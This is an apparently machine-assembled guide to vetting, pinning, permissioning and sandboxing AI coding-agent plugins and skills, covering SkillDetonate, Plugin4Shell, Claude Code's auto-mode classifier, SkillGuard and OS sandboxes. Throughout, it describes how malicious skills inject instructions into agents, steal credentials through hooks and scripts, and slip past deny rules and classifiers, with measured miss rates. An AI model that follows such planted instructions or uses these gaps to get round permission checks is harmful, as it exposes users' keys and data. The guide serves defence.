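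A registry's "passed" label usually comes from running the same kinds of scanner on the package as it was on one day. One TrojanPony fake had passing results from three of them. The scanner should come from its maker's own site. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET found skills that offer to check other skills but run only basic tests. Disguised skills also get past many static scanners, which examine files without running them.

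### Try it in a disposable environment

The fifth step is to run the plugin somewhere that holds nothing worth stealing, such as a virtual machine with decoy keys that the user deletes afterwards. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology automated this step with a tool called SkillDetonate. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*, the tool has an agent use the skill in a sandbox and records interactions with the operating system. It labels data from every sensitive file the skill reads and tracks that data through other files, programs, network connections and the agent's context, so it recognises a stolen key even after the skill has encoded or compressed it.

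SkillDetonate caught 97% of the attacks in a synthetic benchmark, with about 2% false alarms, and 87% of real malicious skills. It took about two and a half minutes per skill. It gave far fewer false alarms than the model-based scanners in MalSkillBench at a similar detection rate, though the comparison is rough because the two teams tested different skills. Its main weakness is that it observes only what the agent does, so it misses an attack if the agent never follows the instruction that triggers it. Most often, this was why it missed real malicious skills.

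A person can do a simpler version with the records described earlier. For report-maker, the consultant would start several sessions so that the template server loads, edit a few unrelated files to trigger the hook, and convert some notes to PDF, including a badly formatted one to see whether the script prints secrets when a conversion fails. Then she would look for any connection or file that isn't on her list.

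A trial with no suspicious behavior can't rule out an action triggered only by a certain date, a particular file or a real cloud account. A key made for the test, with access to an empty account, makes the trial nearly as realistic as a real credential would, without the risk of exposing one.

### What an alarm is worth

If a detector catches 87% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, most of its alarms in a large registry would be false, because harmless skills vastly outnumber malicious ones. In a registry of 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious (roughly the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed), it would flag about 139 malicious skills and 1,997 harmless ones.

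1. The detector flags 87% of the 160 malicious skills, which is about 139, and misses 21.
2. It also flags 2% of the 99,840 harmless skills, which is about 1,997.
3. Of the 2,136 alarms in total, 139 are right, or about 6.5%.

So roughly one alarm in fifteen points to a malicious skill. If *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless skills that it flags, then the share of alarms that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is tiny, *f* matters far more than *d*. Catching all 160 malicious skills would raise the share of correct alarms only to 7.4%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to about 41%.

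The answer also depends on the registry. The next table uses the same detector with three of the measured rates. ESET's rate comes from its count of more than 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000.

| Registry | Malicious per 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 160 | 139 | 1,997 | 6.5% |
| ESET, March to May 2026 | About 333 | 290 | 1,993 | 13% |
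| ClawHub during ClawHavoc, 1 February 2026 | About 11,900 | 10,353 | 1,762 | 85% |

These figures are approximate because they combine a detection rate from real skills with a false-alarm rate from a synthetic benchmark. The false-alarm rate could well be higher on a registry with many unusual but legitimate skills. If it were 23.4%, the rate Sentry's scanner recorded on popular ClawHub skills, fewer than one in a hundred alarms in the first row would be correct, even with 98.4% detection.

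If a registry gets 1,997 false alarms, somebody has to examine the work of 1,997 honest authors. A person choosing one PDF plugin from dozens can more easily reject a flagged one, even though the alarm is probably false, because they lose only a few minutes. If a flagged plugin has no substitute, the decision is harder, and the user has to go back to the flagged line and work out what it does.

A pass also lowers the chance that a randomly chosen skill is malicious, from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 4,700 in the first row. A real user's risk could be well above both numbers, because attackers advertise their skills. A pass also applies only to the copy that the detector examined.

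### Install a pinned copy

Version pinning fixes an installation to one exact copy of the code, so that the copy that runs is the copy somebody reviewed. A setting such as "latest" does not pin the version. According to a Noma Security paper described in Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), MCP servers with this setting fetch new versions each time the agent loads them, whereas skills are usually static files that change only when somebody updates them. Pinning to a named release is better, but a publisher may be able to attach the same name to different code later.

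The most reliable way to pin a plugin's version is by a hash of its content. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and with a well-chosen hash function it is impractical to find different content with the same hash. Git identifies every saved state of a repository, known as a commit, by a 40-character hash. A marketplace can list a plugin with the hash of the commit that its reviewers read.

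A publisher digitally signs a plugin with a private key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature establishes that the holder of the key approved this exact content, but not that the content is safe or that the key is still in the right hands. TrojanPony's Notepad++ updater carried a valid signature and still led to theft. Mend, a company that sells software security tools, argues that skills need signed records of origin and pins that also cover the material a skill refers to. Kapner listed the absence of code signing among the weaknesses of Claude Code's plugins, so for now a user mostly has to rely on hashes.

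An experiment with MCP servers strongly supports Mend's point about referenced material. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that James Lagermann of the network-security company Corelight found a server on an administrator's workstation that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks. This happened even though the configuration, which nobody changed, named one exact release of the server. Of the server's 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles encryption.

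The program that launched the server caused this. It installed the named release but ignored the project's lock file, which lists every dependency with its version and hash, so it chose the dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the server's environment. Lagermann's team then examined 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and their own lab, and found that the recommended installation methods for 23 could fetch new dependencies in this way. The sample is small and comes from one company, but the launchers are widely used, and report-maker's template server could easily be started by one.

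Corelight's remedy was to install each server once from its lock file, start that installed copy directly and turn off update checks. It started five servers this way 457 times over two weeks, and the installed packages matched the list from the first day every time.

To install report-maker, the consultant could copy the reviewed files into a repository that only she can change, then create a small marketplace that lists the bundle by its commit hash. She would install the bundle from there for one project, leave automatic updates off, and have the template server start from its installed copy. This takes perhaps an hour the first time. Afterwards, neither the publisher nor anyone who takes over the publisher's account can change what runs on her laptop, unless some part of the plugin still fetches instructions or code while it runs.

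A plugin with a fixed version also stops receiving security updates. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages were security-sensitive. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night, which is more than most individuals will do. A reasonable minimum is to review each plugin's changes monthly and update promptly when somebody reports a serious flaw. Reviewing an update takes less work than the original review, because the user can compare the old and new copies and repeat the earlier steps only for the changed lines and any new outside items.

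Waiting a week before installing a routine update adds some protection, because other people may find a problem first. But the Paperclip operator's poisoned skills stayed available for three weeks, so waiting does not replace reading the changes to a skill.

### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

To pin a plugin to a fixed version, the software installing it must request the pinned copy and then check that it received that copy. On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned copy but did not check what they received. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had successfully installed the pinned commit. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell and built working demonstrations against all four agents.

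Even if the marketplace's reviewers had done everything properly, the user would still have received code that nobody had reviewed. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the missing check as a single line that compares the code on disk with the pin and stops if they differ. The check has to happen inside the agent because the download happens there.

Automatic updating made the flaw worse. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that background updates repeated the same unchecked step, so a swap could reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without any action by them. AIR describes these updates as the default in Claude Code and Codex, though Claude Code turns them on by default for only some marketplaces.

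AIR told the four companies in June, and their responses differed. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Response | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | The release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | The change log lists the new check |
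| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No entry describes such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it | Google directs users to its newer agent, Antigravity |

Digital Matters also found no security advisory from any of the four companies and no entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Someone who relied on the release notes to decide whether to update Claude Code would have had no reason to install the fix. The agent should therefore stay up to date even when the notes list only small repairs, but its plugins should stay at their current versions until somebody has reviewed the new ones.

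According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub disputes how exposed Copilot users are, saying its platform blocks the kind of repository naming that the swap requires. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Both statements can be true, and Copilot users can protect themselves by installing plugins only from GitHub until a fix arrives. This doesn't protect Gemini CLI, which had a different version of the flaw. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, recommends turning off automatic updates wherever an agent's verification is incomplete.

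Users can also make the missing comparison themselves. After installing report-maker, the consultant can use tools that come with every major operating system to calculate a hash for each installed file and compare it with the hash of the same file in the copy she reviewed. A mismatch may be innocent, for example if the installer generated the file, and she can open the file to check. Because the comparison doesn't involve the agent, it would catch a swapped copy whether or not the agent's developer had fixed the flaw. She would have to repeat it after every update.

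## Setting permissions on what a plugin may do

A plugin that has passed a review and matches its pinned copy can still do harm. Reviewers overlook things, non-malicious scripts mishandle secrets, and a skill can send the agent to a web page that somebody has changed since the review. Permissions determine whether an action goes ahead when the agent attempts it. The four main types are asking the user each time, standing rules, a classifier model that evaluates each action, and a manifest that lists what one plugin may use. The table describes Claude Code as of late November 2026, except for the last row, which describes SkillGuard, a research system from Australia.

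| Model | Who decides | When | On what information | If no rule or entry matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user | Just before the action | The command or file, often with a short description | Claude Code asks; an unattended run refuses by default |
| Standing rules | Whoever wrote the rules | In advance | The tool's name and the text of the request | The session's permission mode decides |
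| Classifier | A second model | Just before the action | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The classifier judges the action; if it gives no verdict, Claude Code refuses |
| Manifest | The plugin's author proposes and the user accepts | In advance, with a check at each action | The kind of resource the action needs | SkillGuard refuses |

Runtimes combine these models. Claude Code checks its rules first, then applies the permission mode to any action the rules don't cover. Manual mode prompts the user, auto mode uses the classifier, `dontAsk` mode denies the action, and `bypassPermissions` mode allows nearly everything. Codex has a comparable setting called the approval policy, according to lecture slides from UT Austin.

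### Prompts and approval fatigue

In Manual mode, a prompt for permission to run a shell command shows the command and a short description of its purpose. The agent writes that description, so a skill that has misled the agent may also mislead the person reading the prompt.

The user can refuse a command, approve it once, or approve it and stop the prompts for similar commands. According to Anthropic, approval of a file edit lasts only until the session ends, but the last choice for commands saves a rule for every later session in the same repository, so one careless approval can let similar commands run without a prompt in those sessions.

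Permission prompts help only if people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People evidently can review an agent's proposals when the decisions are large and infrequent. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, though, since most prompts concern harmless commands.

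In a controlled study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after fifty or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

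The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer at home. Anthropic was also arguing for its own new default. A more realistic test might narrow the gap, but the result would have to change enormously for prompts to be a dependable defence.

Many users have also switched the prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node.js program, so they would approve almost any script bundled with a plugin. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode.

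One remedy is to ask users for permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) states that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Prompts fall because Claude Code, by default, runs sandboxed shell commands without asking and relies on the operating system to limit what they can reach. Anthropic did not publish the sample or method behind the figure, which doesn't measure how many thefts sandboxing prevented. Fewer prompts should leave users with more attention for the remaining ones, but even fresh testers missed five in six dangerous commands.

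### Rules on commands and rules on resources

A permission rule names a tool and, optionally, a pattern that the request must match. When the agent requests an action, Claude Code looks for a match in a fixed order:

1. If a deny rule matches, Claude Code blocks the action.
2. If an ask rule matches, it prompts the user.
3. If an allow rule matches, the action runs.
4. If nothing matches, the permission mode decides.

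Claude Code applies the first rule that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. If the consultant denies every command that begins with `aws`, she can't add an exception for one that only lists files. A deny rule at any level of settings also overrides an allow rule at any other, so a project's settings can't allow what she has denied. Claude Code enforces the rules itself rather than relying on the model, so a skill's instructions to the model can't override them.

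Rules for shell commands match the text of the command, but the same action can be written in many ways. Anthropic gives the example of a rule against commands that begin with `git push`, which misses a push written with an option between the two words. If an allow rule misses a command, the user usually gets an extra prompt, but if a deny rule misses one, the command passes to the permission mode, which may approve it. Anthropic therefore describes such a deny rule as covering the form of the command that the agent usually produces, not as a security boundary around the program.

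Plugins make the weakness worse because a plugin's developer can give a bundled script any name. If report-maker's PDF script uploaded a client's notes, the agent's command would contain the script's name and perhaps a file path, so no rule against commands that upload files would match it.

A rule that names the files to protect avoids having to guess how a command will be worded. The consultant can deny reads of anything under `~/.ssh`. If a project contains a link to her private key, Claude Code blocks a read through the link too, because a deny rule applies when either the requested path or the real file matches. The rule covers the agent's file tools, shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading files, and commands that take a file as their input.

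Even this rule has a gap, because Claude Code checks the path before an action and doesn't monitor what happens afterwards. If a Python script opens the key itself, Claude Code never checks that path, and only the operating system can block the access. According to guidance from the University of Vermont, permission rules govern the agent's built-in tools, while the sandbox's file rules govern shell commands and the programs they start but not the built-in reading tool. A user who wants to protect a folder therefore needs both. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code merges the paths from permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so the user doesn't have to write them twice.

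### Plugin parts that the rules miss

Permission rules apply to requests that the agent makes through its tools, but report-maker's edit hook runs without such a request. Even if the consultant denied the agent all access to `~/.aws`, the hook could still read the folder.

Permission rules also can't stop the template server from running. A rule can apply to one tool or all the tools of an MCP server, so she could stop the agent from requesting templates. To stop the server itself, she has to disable it or the whole plugin.

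A plugin can also influence permission decisions, because a hook that runs before an action can approve it without prompting the user. Deny and ask rules still apply, which is a good reason to write them for anything important instead of relying on Manual mode to prompt.

Mods run inside Claude Code. If the machine has no managed settings and the session has no Team or Enterprise login, a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block. Many people who work alone have this setup, so the consultant should check that none of her plugins contains a mod before relying on her deny rules.

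A stronger option for organisations is to allow only centrally managed hooks. According to Anthropic, this administrator setting blocks hooks from users, projects and ordinary plugins. Plugins that the administrator has forced on are exempt, so reviewers can focus on that shorter list.

### A classifier that decides in the user's place

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a second model. With version 2.1.283 or later, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in this mode by default, according to Anthropic. Each action goes through the following steps:

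1. Claude Code applies the permission rules, but it sets aside allow rules so broad that they would let any code run.
2. It approves read-only actions and most edits inside the project.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, an interactive session returns to prompting the user.

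The first time the agent's file tools try to read files outside the project, auto mode asks once whether to allow such reads. One of the answers blocks them in every later session and every mode. Anyone who keeps keys on the machine should choose that answer, though it doesn't restrict scripts.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own explanations or the results of its actions. It removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results so that hostile text in a web page or file can't reach the classifier directly. The classifier did worse when Anthropic tested it with a fuller transcript.

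The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check, tuned to be suspicious, passes most actions, and the model reasons carefully only about those that the check flags. Anthropic measured both stages on an earlier version of the system:

| Test set | Errors after the quick check | Errors after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
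| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

The careful stage removes most of the false alarms but causes more misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. The set of 52 is small, and the system has changed since. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later ran a test with attacks inserted into real coding sessions. In that test, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

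How well auto mode protects against a malicious plugin depends on how the plugin carries out its attack. The default rules block downloading and running code from outside, so auto mode would have had a good chance of stopping the setup instruction in the fake Paperclip skills. A harmful script bundled with the plugin is harder to catch. The classifier can assess code that the agent has just written, because writing it is one of the agent's actions, but Claude Code doesn't send it the text of bundled scripts. It would have to assess report-maker's PDF script mostly by the command that starts it. Actions that hooks and servers take on their own don't pass through the classifier.

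Auto mode is therefore better than approving prompts without reading them, but not as good as having a person read each command carefully. Anthropic says much the same, and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. A user can also tell the agent in conversation not to do something, and the classifier will enforce it. However, that instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, while a deny rule stays in effect.

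### SkillGuard and the enforced manifest

Prompts, rules and the classifier apply to the whole session, so report-maker gets the same treatment as every other plugin. A manifest applies to only one plugin, and the `allowed-tools` field can't replace it because that field removes prompts without limiting what the plugin may do. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a manifest that does set limits and tests how much it helps.

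A SkillGuard manifest is a list of entries. Each entry names a capability, such as reading a file or posting data to the web, and gives it one of three effects: allow, confirm or deny. It can also carry constraints, for example that the skill may write only inside the project folder. SkillGuard then works as follows:

1. At the start of a session, it loads a set of default permissions for the workspace.
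2. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the entries in that skill's manifest to the session's policy.
3. Before each action, it translates the agent's request into a capability and looks for an entry whose constraints fit.
4. If the entry's effect is "confirm", the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session, or refuse.
5. If the action is a shell command, a small read-only agent examines the command and any project scripts it refers to, infers what they need, and checks those capabilities too.

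Approval for the session keeps the manifest entry's constraints. If the consultant lets a skill write to her reports folder all afternoon, that approval doesn't cover writing elsewhere. The fifth step is needed because a command's text reveals little about its effects. In one test, attackers had modified a skill for editing Word documents by adding a "backup" script that would post the document to an outside server. The manifest had no entry for posting to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script before it ran. SkillGuard also blocks a command if it can't infer the command's effects.

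Pan and colleagues are inconsistent about undeclared capabilities. In one passage they leave the decision to the user, and in another they call for refusal. Their experiments used refusal.

To test whether the manifest's vocabulary was rich enough, they collected 1,260 skills, twenty from each category on skillsmp, and noted every resource that the agent was instructed to use. The vocabulary covered 1,407 of 1,408 mentions, or 99.93%. All of the mentions came from 784 skills, since the other 476 included no particular resource. Skill authors could therefore describe nearly everything they ask for, but the test did not measure whether they would do so honestly.

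The security test used 50 skills from a public benchmark, each in a safe version and two tampered ones. One tampered version blended the harmful instruction into the skill's normal work, and the other stated it bluntly. Three agents ran every tampered skill with and without SkillGuard. The last column shows how often the agent still finished the user's legitimate task under the blended attack.

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Blunt attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
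|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 of 50, then 27 | 28 of 50, then 18 | 39 of 42, then 39 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 of 50, then 3 | 24 of 50, then 7 | 40 of 41, then 32 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 50, then 1 | 3 of 50, then 2 | 29 of 41, then 29 |
| All three | 35.3%, then 20.7% | 36.7%, then 18.0% | 87.1%, then 80.6% |

The second figure in each cell is the result with SkillGuard. The manifest helped Codex most, but Codex completed a fifth fewer tasks with it, probably because some manifests omitted things the work needed. Average token use rose by 24.7%. Running time nearly doubled for Codex, which tended to look for another plan after a refusal, and fell by 43% for Claude Code, which tended to stop.

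### Why many attacks remained

Of the 108 attacks that succeeded without SkillGuard, the equivalent of 58 still succeeded with it. Pan and colleagues found two main causes. Some attacks used a permission the skill legitimately had. For example, an email skill's manifest allowed it to send email, and a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger used that permission. In other attacks, the harm was entirely in the content. One had the agent replace politically sensitive words in a document, which takes the same reading and writing as a legitimate edit.

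Finer constraints would stop some of the first kind. If the manifest could name the web addresses a skill may contact, an email skill couldn't send data to an unrelated site. It could still forward the inbox through the proper email service, unless the manifest also restricted the recipients. Listing the resources a skill may edit also doesn't prevent it from making harmful edits to them.

The test also approved every request that a manifest declared, even those marked for confirmation. Pan and colleagues therefore regard their results as a lower bound, because a real user might refuse some. Such refusals would probably improve the results only modestly, given the testers who let through 86% of dangerous commands.

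The experiment probably also overstates how well the method works, because two researchers wrote each manifest from the safe version of the skill, before the attack was added. This matches a case where a thief takes over an honest project but can't change the approved manifest. In ClawHavoc, the thieves were the authors. They could have declared network and file access in the manifest, and a user would have had to notice that this was too broad for the advertised job. That is still easier than reading all the code, and it is probably the main benefit of a manifest against a dishonest author.

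### Manifests for servers and policies for tool calls

SkillGuard checks actions through the agent's own hooks, so it needs no changes to the runtime but covers only what the agent does. Report-maker's template server could read the consultant's keys without SkillGuard detecting it. *AgentBound* (2025) addresses that case by giving each MCP server a manifest of the general capabilities it needs. A component called AgentBox confines the running server to those capabilities at the operating-system level. Hostile text in a prompt can't remove this limit, which applies whether the agent called the server or the server acted alone.

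Pan and colleagues point out that AgentBound's permissions apply to servers, so they don't govern a skill's instructions or work that one skill passes to another. A skill's instructions could still lead the agent to misuse a perfectly confined server.

*Progent* (2025) applies its policy to the agent's tool calls. A rule can allow or forbid a tool, specify what happens after a refusal, and restrict the tool's arguments, for example by letting an email tool write only to certain recipients. The email skill lacked this kind of constraint.

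Progent can have a language model write these rules for each task. The model reads the user's request, picks the relevant tools and limits their arguments. After a tool returns a result, the model checks whether the limits need to change. If the consultant asks for a report on one client, the policy could start with that client's folder and add a template folder once a tool result shows which template applies.

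Updating the policy this way is risky because hostile text in a tool's result may lead the model to relax the restrictions, according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). Claude Code's classifier avoids this risk by not receiving tool results, but it loses useful context. The paper also notes that Progent does not address attacks that work through the agent's written answers, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, although Progent includes tools that check the policies for errors.

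| System | What the permissions attach to | Where enforcement happens | Main gap for a plugin like report-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillGuard | A skill | At the agent's actions | Hooks and servers that act alone |
| AgentBound | An MCP server | In the operating system | The skill's instructions |
| Progent | The agent's tool calls | At each call | Anything a program does after it starts |

### Lessons from phones and browsers

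Pan and colleagues modelled SkillGuard on Android, which has used manifests since its beginning. Until version 6 in 2015, users had to accept an app's whole list of permissions to install it. Android now asks for sensitive permissions when the app first uses them, and later versions added an option to grant some of them only once. A request for the microphone is easier to judge when the user has just pressed a record button. SkillGuard applies the same idea by letting users grant a permission once or for the whole session, and it would be wise to keep the number of such requests small.

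Android's permissions are less helpful for network access. Any app that declares a need for the internet gets it without a prompt and may contact any address. Browser extensions do better in principle, because they can declare the sites on which they work. In practice, many request access to every site, which some of them need, and users get used to accepting it. Plugin runtimes could copy one of Chrome's rules. If an update to an extension asks for significantly broader permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts them. Under the same rule, if an update to report-maker requested access to the `~/.aws` folder, the plugin would be disabled until the user agreed.

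The comparison with phones is limited because a phone keeps each app separate and identifies which one is requesting the camera. Several skills share a single agent, and their instructions mix in its context window, so it may be impossible to tell which skill caused an action. A skill can also affect the agent's decisions before any request reaches the permission system.

### A manifest for report-maker

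A useful manifest for report-maker would have a separate entry for each part that executes code, plus one for its instructions. In plain words:

| Part | May do without asking | Must ask first |
|---|---|---|
| PDF script | Read the current project's notes; create PDFs in its reports folder | Replace an existing report |
| Edit hook | Receive the name of the changed file; write to one status file | Nothing |
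| Template server | Contact the publisher's template address; read and write its own template folder | Nothing |
| Instructions | Have the agent run the PDF script and request a template from a fixed list of names | Have the agent run any other command |

The manifest refuses everything else, including access to credentials and changes to the agent's settings or standing instructions.

Suppose the consultant asks for a report from Tuesday's notes. The agent requests the template "client-report", which is on the list, and the server fetches it from the permitted address. The script reads the notes and creates a PDF. The hook may run during the work and update its status file. She sees a prompt only if a report with the same name already exists, and that prompt is easy to answer.

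The altered edit hook described earlier reads her AWS keys and sends them to an outside server. The manifest permits neither action, but whether anything stops the hook depends on how the manifest is enforced. SkillGuard would not catch it, because the hook acts without the agent. Confinement like AgentBound's would block both the file read and the connection, but only if somebody extended it from servers to hooks.

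A subtler attack could hide text in a template telling the agent to include the client's notes in its next template request, which would send them to the publisher. A manifest that listed only addresses would allow the request, since the publisher's address is permitted. The fixed list of template names blocks it because the notes aren't a valid name.

Agent Skills has no binding manifest, so for now the consultant has to approximate this one for report-maker with Claude Code's settings. She can deny the agent's file tools access to her credential folders, add an ask rule for the PDF script, and stay in auto mode for everything else. The ask rule prompts her even in auto mode and overrides the script's pre-approval in the skill's header. If she has copied the templates to her own machine, she can also disable the server. These settings limit the agent, but the hook can still open any file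 her account can reach.

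## Confining plugins with sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

A sandbox limits the files, network addresses and other programs that a process can reach while it runs, whereas permission rules decide whether an action may start. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces these limits. Anthropic points out that they hold even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests. However, a sandbox protects against only the processes inside it, and Claude Code's built-in sandbox leaves two of report-maker's three programs outside.

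### How an operating system confines a process

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a system call. The kernel normally checks only whether the user's account may do what the program asks. A sandbox adds limits for one process and every process it starts.

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use the built-in Seatbelt framework. The runtime gives Seatbelt a profile of what the process may read, write and connect to, and the kernel blocks everything else. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, an open-source tool that relies on namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of one part of the system. In its own file namespace, the process sees only the folders bubblewrap has put there, some of them read-only. In its own network namespace, it has no connection to the outside. Windows users can get the Linux protection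 through Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2). Codex also has a sandbox for Windows itself, but Claude Code doesn't.

A system-call filter, called seccomp on Linux, can block whole types of request to the operating system. Codex applies one by default. In Claude Code, the filter is an optional package that blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate. The program at the other end of a socket may have more power than the sandboxed process. For example, a process that can send instructions to Docker, which many developers use to run containers, can use it to reach files anywhere on the machine.

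A confined process may still need the internet, perhaps to download a library. Claude Code therefore runs a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards a connection only if the host is on an allowlist. Suppose an attacker has altered report-maker's PDF script to steal AWS keys, and the consultant has turned on Claude Code's sandbox with its default settings in Manual mode. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, the theft would go like this:

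1. The agent asks to run the script, and Claude Code starts it inside the sandbox.
2. The script opens her AWS credentials file. The kernel allows this, because sandboxed commands can by default read nearly the whole computer.
3. The script tries to contact the attacker's server. It has no direct route to the network, so the request goes to the proxy.
4. The proxy doesn't find the server on the allowlist, which starts empty, and the connection waits while Claude Code asks the consultant.

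The default settings prevent this theft only if she refuses. She might agree, since a PDF tool could plausibly need to download a font. If she had blocked reads of `~/.aws`, the script would have failed at the second step, whatever she answered.

### Why file limits and egress control need each other

A script with file limits but no limits on outgoing network traffic can still send out everything it is allowed to read. Report-maker's script needs to read the client's notes, so file limits can't block access to them. Only restricting the network addresses it can reach can stop it from sending the notes to a stranger.

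Egress control alone is also weak, because a script that can write anywhere can use another program to send the data. It could add a line to a shell startup file, which would run outside the sandbox with full network access the next time the user opens a terminal. It could also copy a key into a project file that the user later publishes without noticing the key.

Claude Code lets users turn off file isolation while keeping the network limits. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed command could then rewrite startup files or Claude Code's settings to widen its access on the next run. With file isolation on, the sandbox blocks writes to the locations Claude Code loads settings, skills and hooks from, even inside the project folder. Anthropic's list of these locations doesn't include a project's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, so checksums on those files remain useful.

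File rules don't protect secrets in environment variables, but Claude Code can remove listed variables before each sandboxed command starts. It has no built-in list of secrets, so users have to name each variable and each credential file.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container packages a program with its own files and runs it in separate namespaces, so the program seems to have a machine to itself. Folders on the host, the computer running the container, are not visible to the program unless someone mounts them (makes them available inside the container). This makes a container easier to reason about than a sandbox that starts with the whole disk readable. However, all containers on a machine share its kernel, so a serious kernel flaw could let a program in one container reach the host.

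A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps it apart from the host. A process that takes complete control of that kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host. Virtual machines used to be slow to start and awkward for everyday work. Newer products reduce these problems by using microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines.

Neither technology protects what the user makes available inside it. If the consultant mounts her home folder so that her tools can find their settings, report-maker can read her SSH keys there as easily as before.

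### What each option encloses

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares the ways to isolate Claude Code and rates how much effort each takes to set up. The table adds what each option means for report-maker.

| Option | What lies inside the boundary | Kernel | Report-maker's parts inside | Set-up effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell sandbox | Commands that the agent runs, and the processes they start | Shared | PDF script | Minimal on a Mac, low on Linux |
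| Whole-process sandbox | Claude Code with its file tools, hooks and MCP servers | Shared | All three | Low |
| Container | Claude Code and the development tools | Shared | All three | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | A full operating system | Its own | All three | High |
| Cloud session | A full operating system on Anthropic's machines | Its own | All three, if the bundle loads there | None, but needs a subscription |

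The shell sandbox is the easiest to turn on, and it helps with approval fatigue. It suits a skill with only instructions and a script, but not a bundle that also has a hook and a server.

The whole-process option uses Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime package, which applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to Claude Code and everything it starts. These limits cover the hook and the template server as well as the script. As of November 2026, Anthropic labels the package a beta research preview. For a bundle with hooks or servers, it is probably the best balance of effort and protection on a personal laptop.

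Wrapping the whole process gives every plugin inside the boundary the same access as Claude Code itself, which must be able to contact Anthropic's servers and write to `~/.claude`, where it keeps its settings and a store of its own login credentials. All three parts of report-maker also share whatever access the project needs, which may include hosts that only one of them uses.

The runtime can also wrap a single MCP server or helper program. The consultant installs report-maker from her own reviewed copy, so she could edit the lines that start the hook and the server to launch each one through the runtime with its own settings. The hook could then write only one status file, with no network access, and the server could contact only the template address. This comes close to enforcing the manifest she wanted, but she would have to redo the edits after each update and test that both parts still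 worked.

A container or virtual machine is better for a plugin from an unknown author or an agent that works unattended. Anthropic says that sessions with permission checks turned off should always run in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, and that the shell sandbox isn't enough for fully unattended work.

### Codex, OpenClaw and Docker Sandboxes

Defaults differ so much between products that advice written for one can mislead users of another. The dates in the table are those of the documentation.

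| | Claude Code (October 2026) | Codex (mid-2026) | OpenClaw (May 2026) | Docker Sandboxes (late 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
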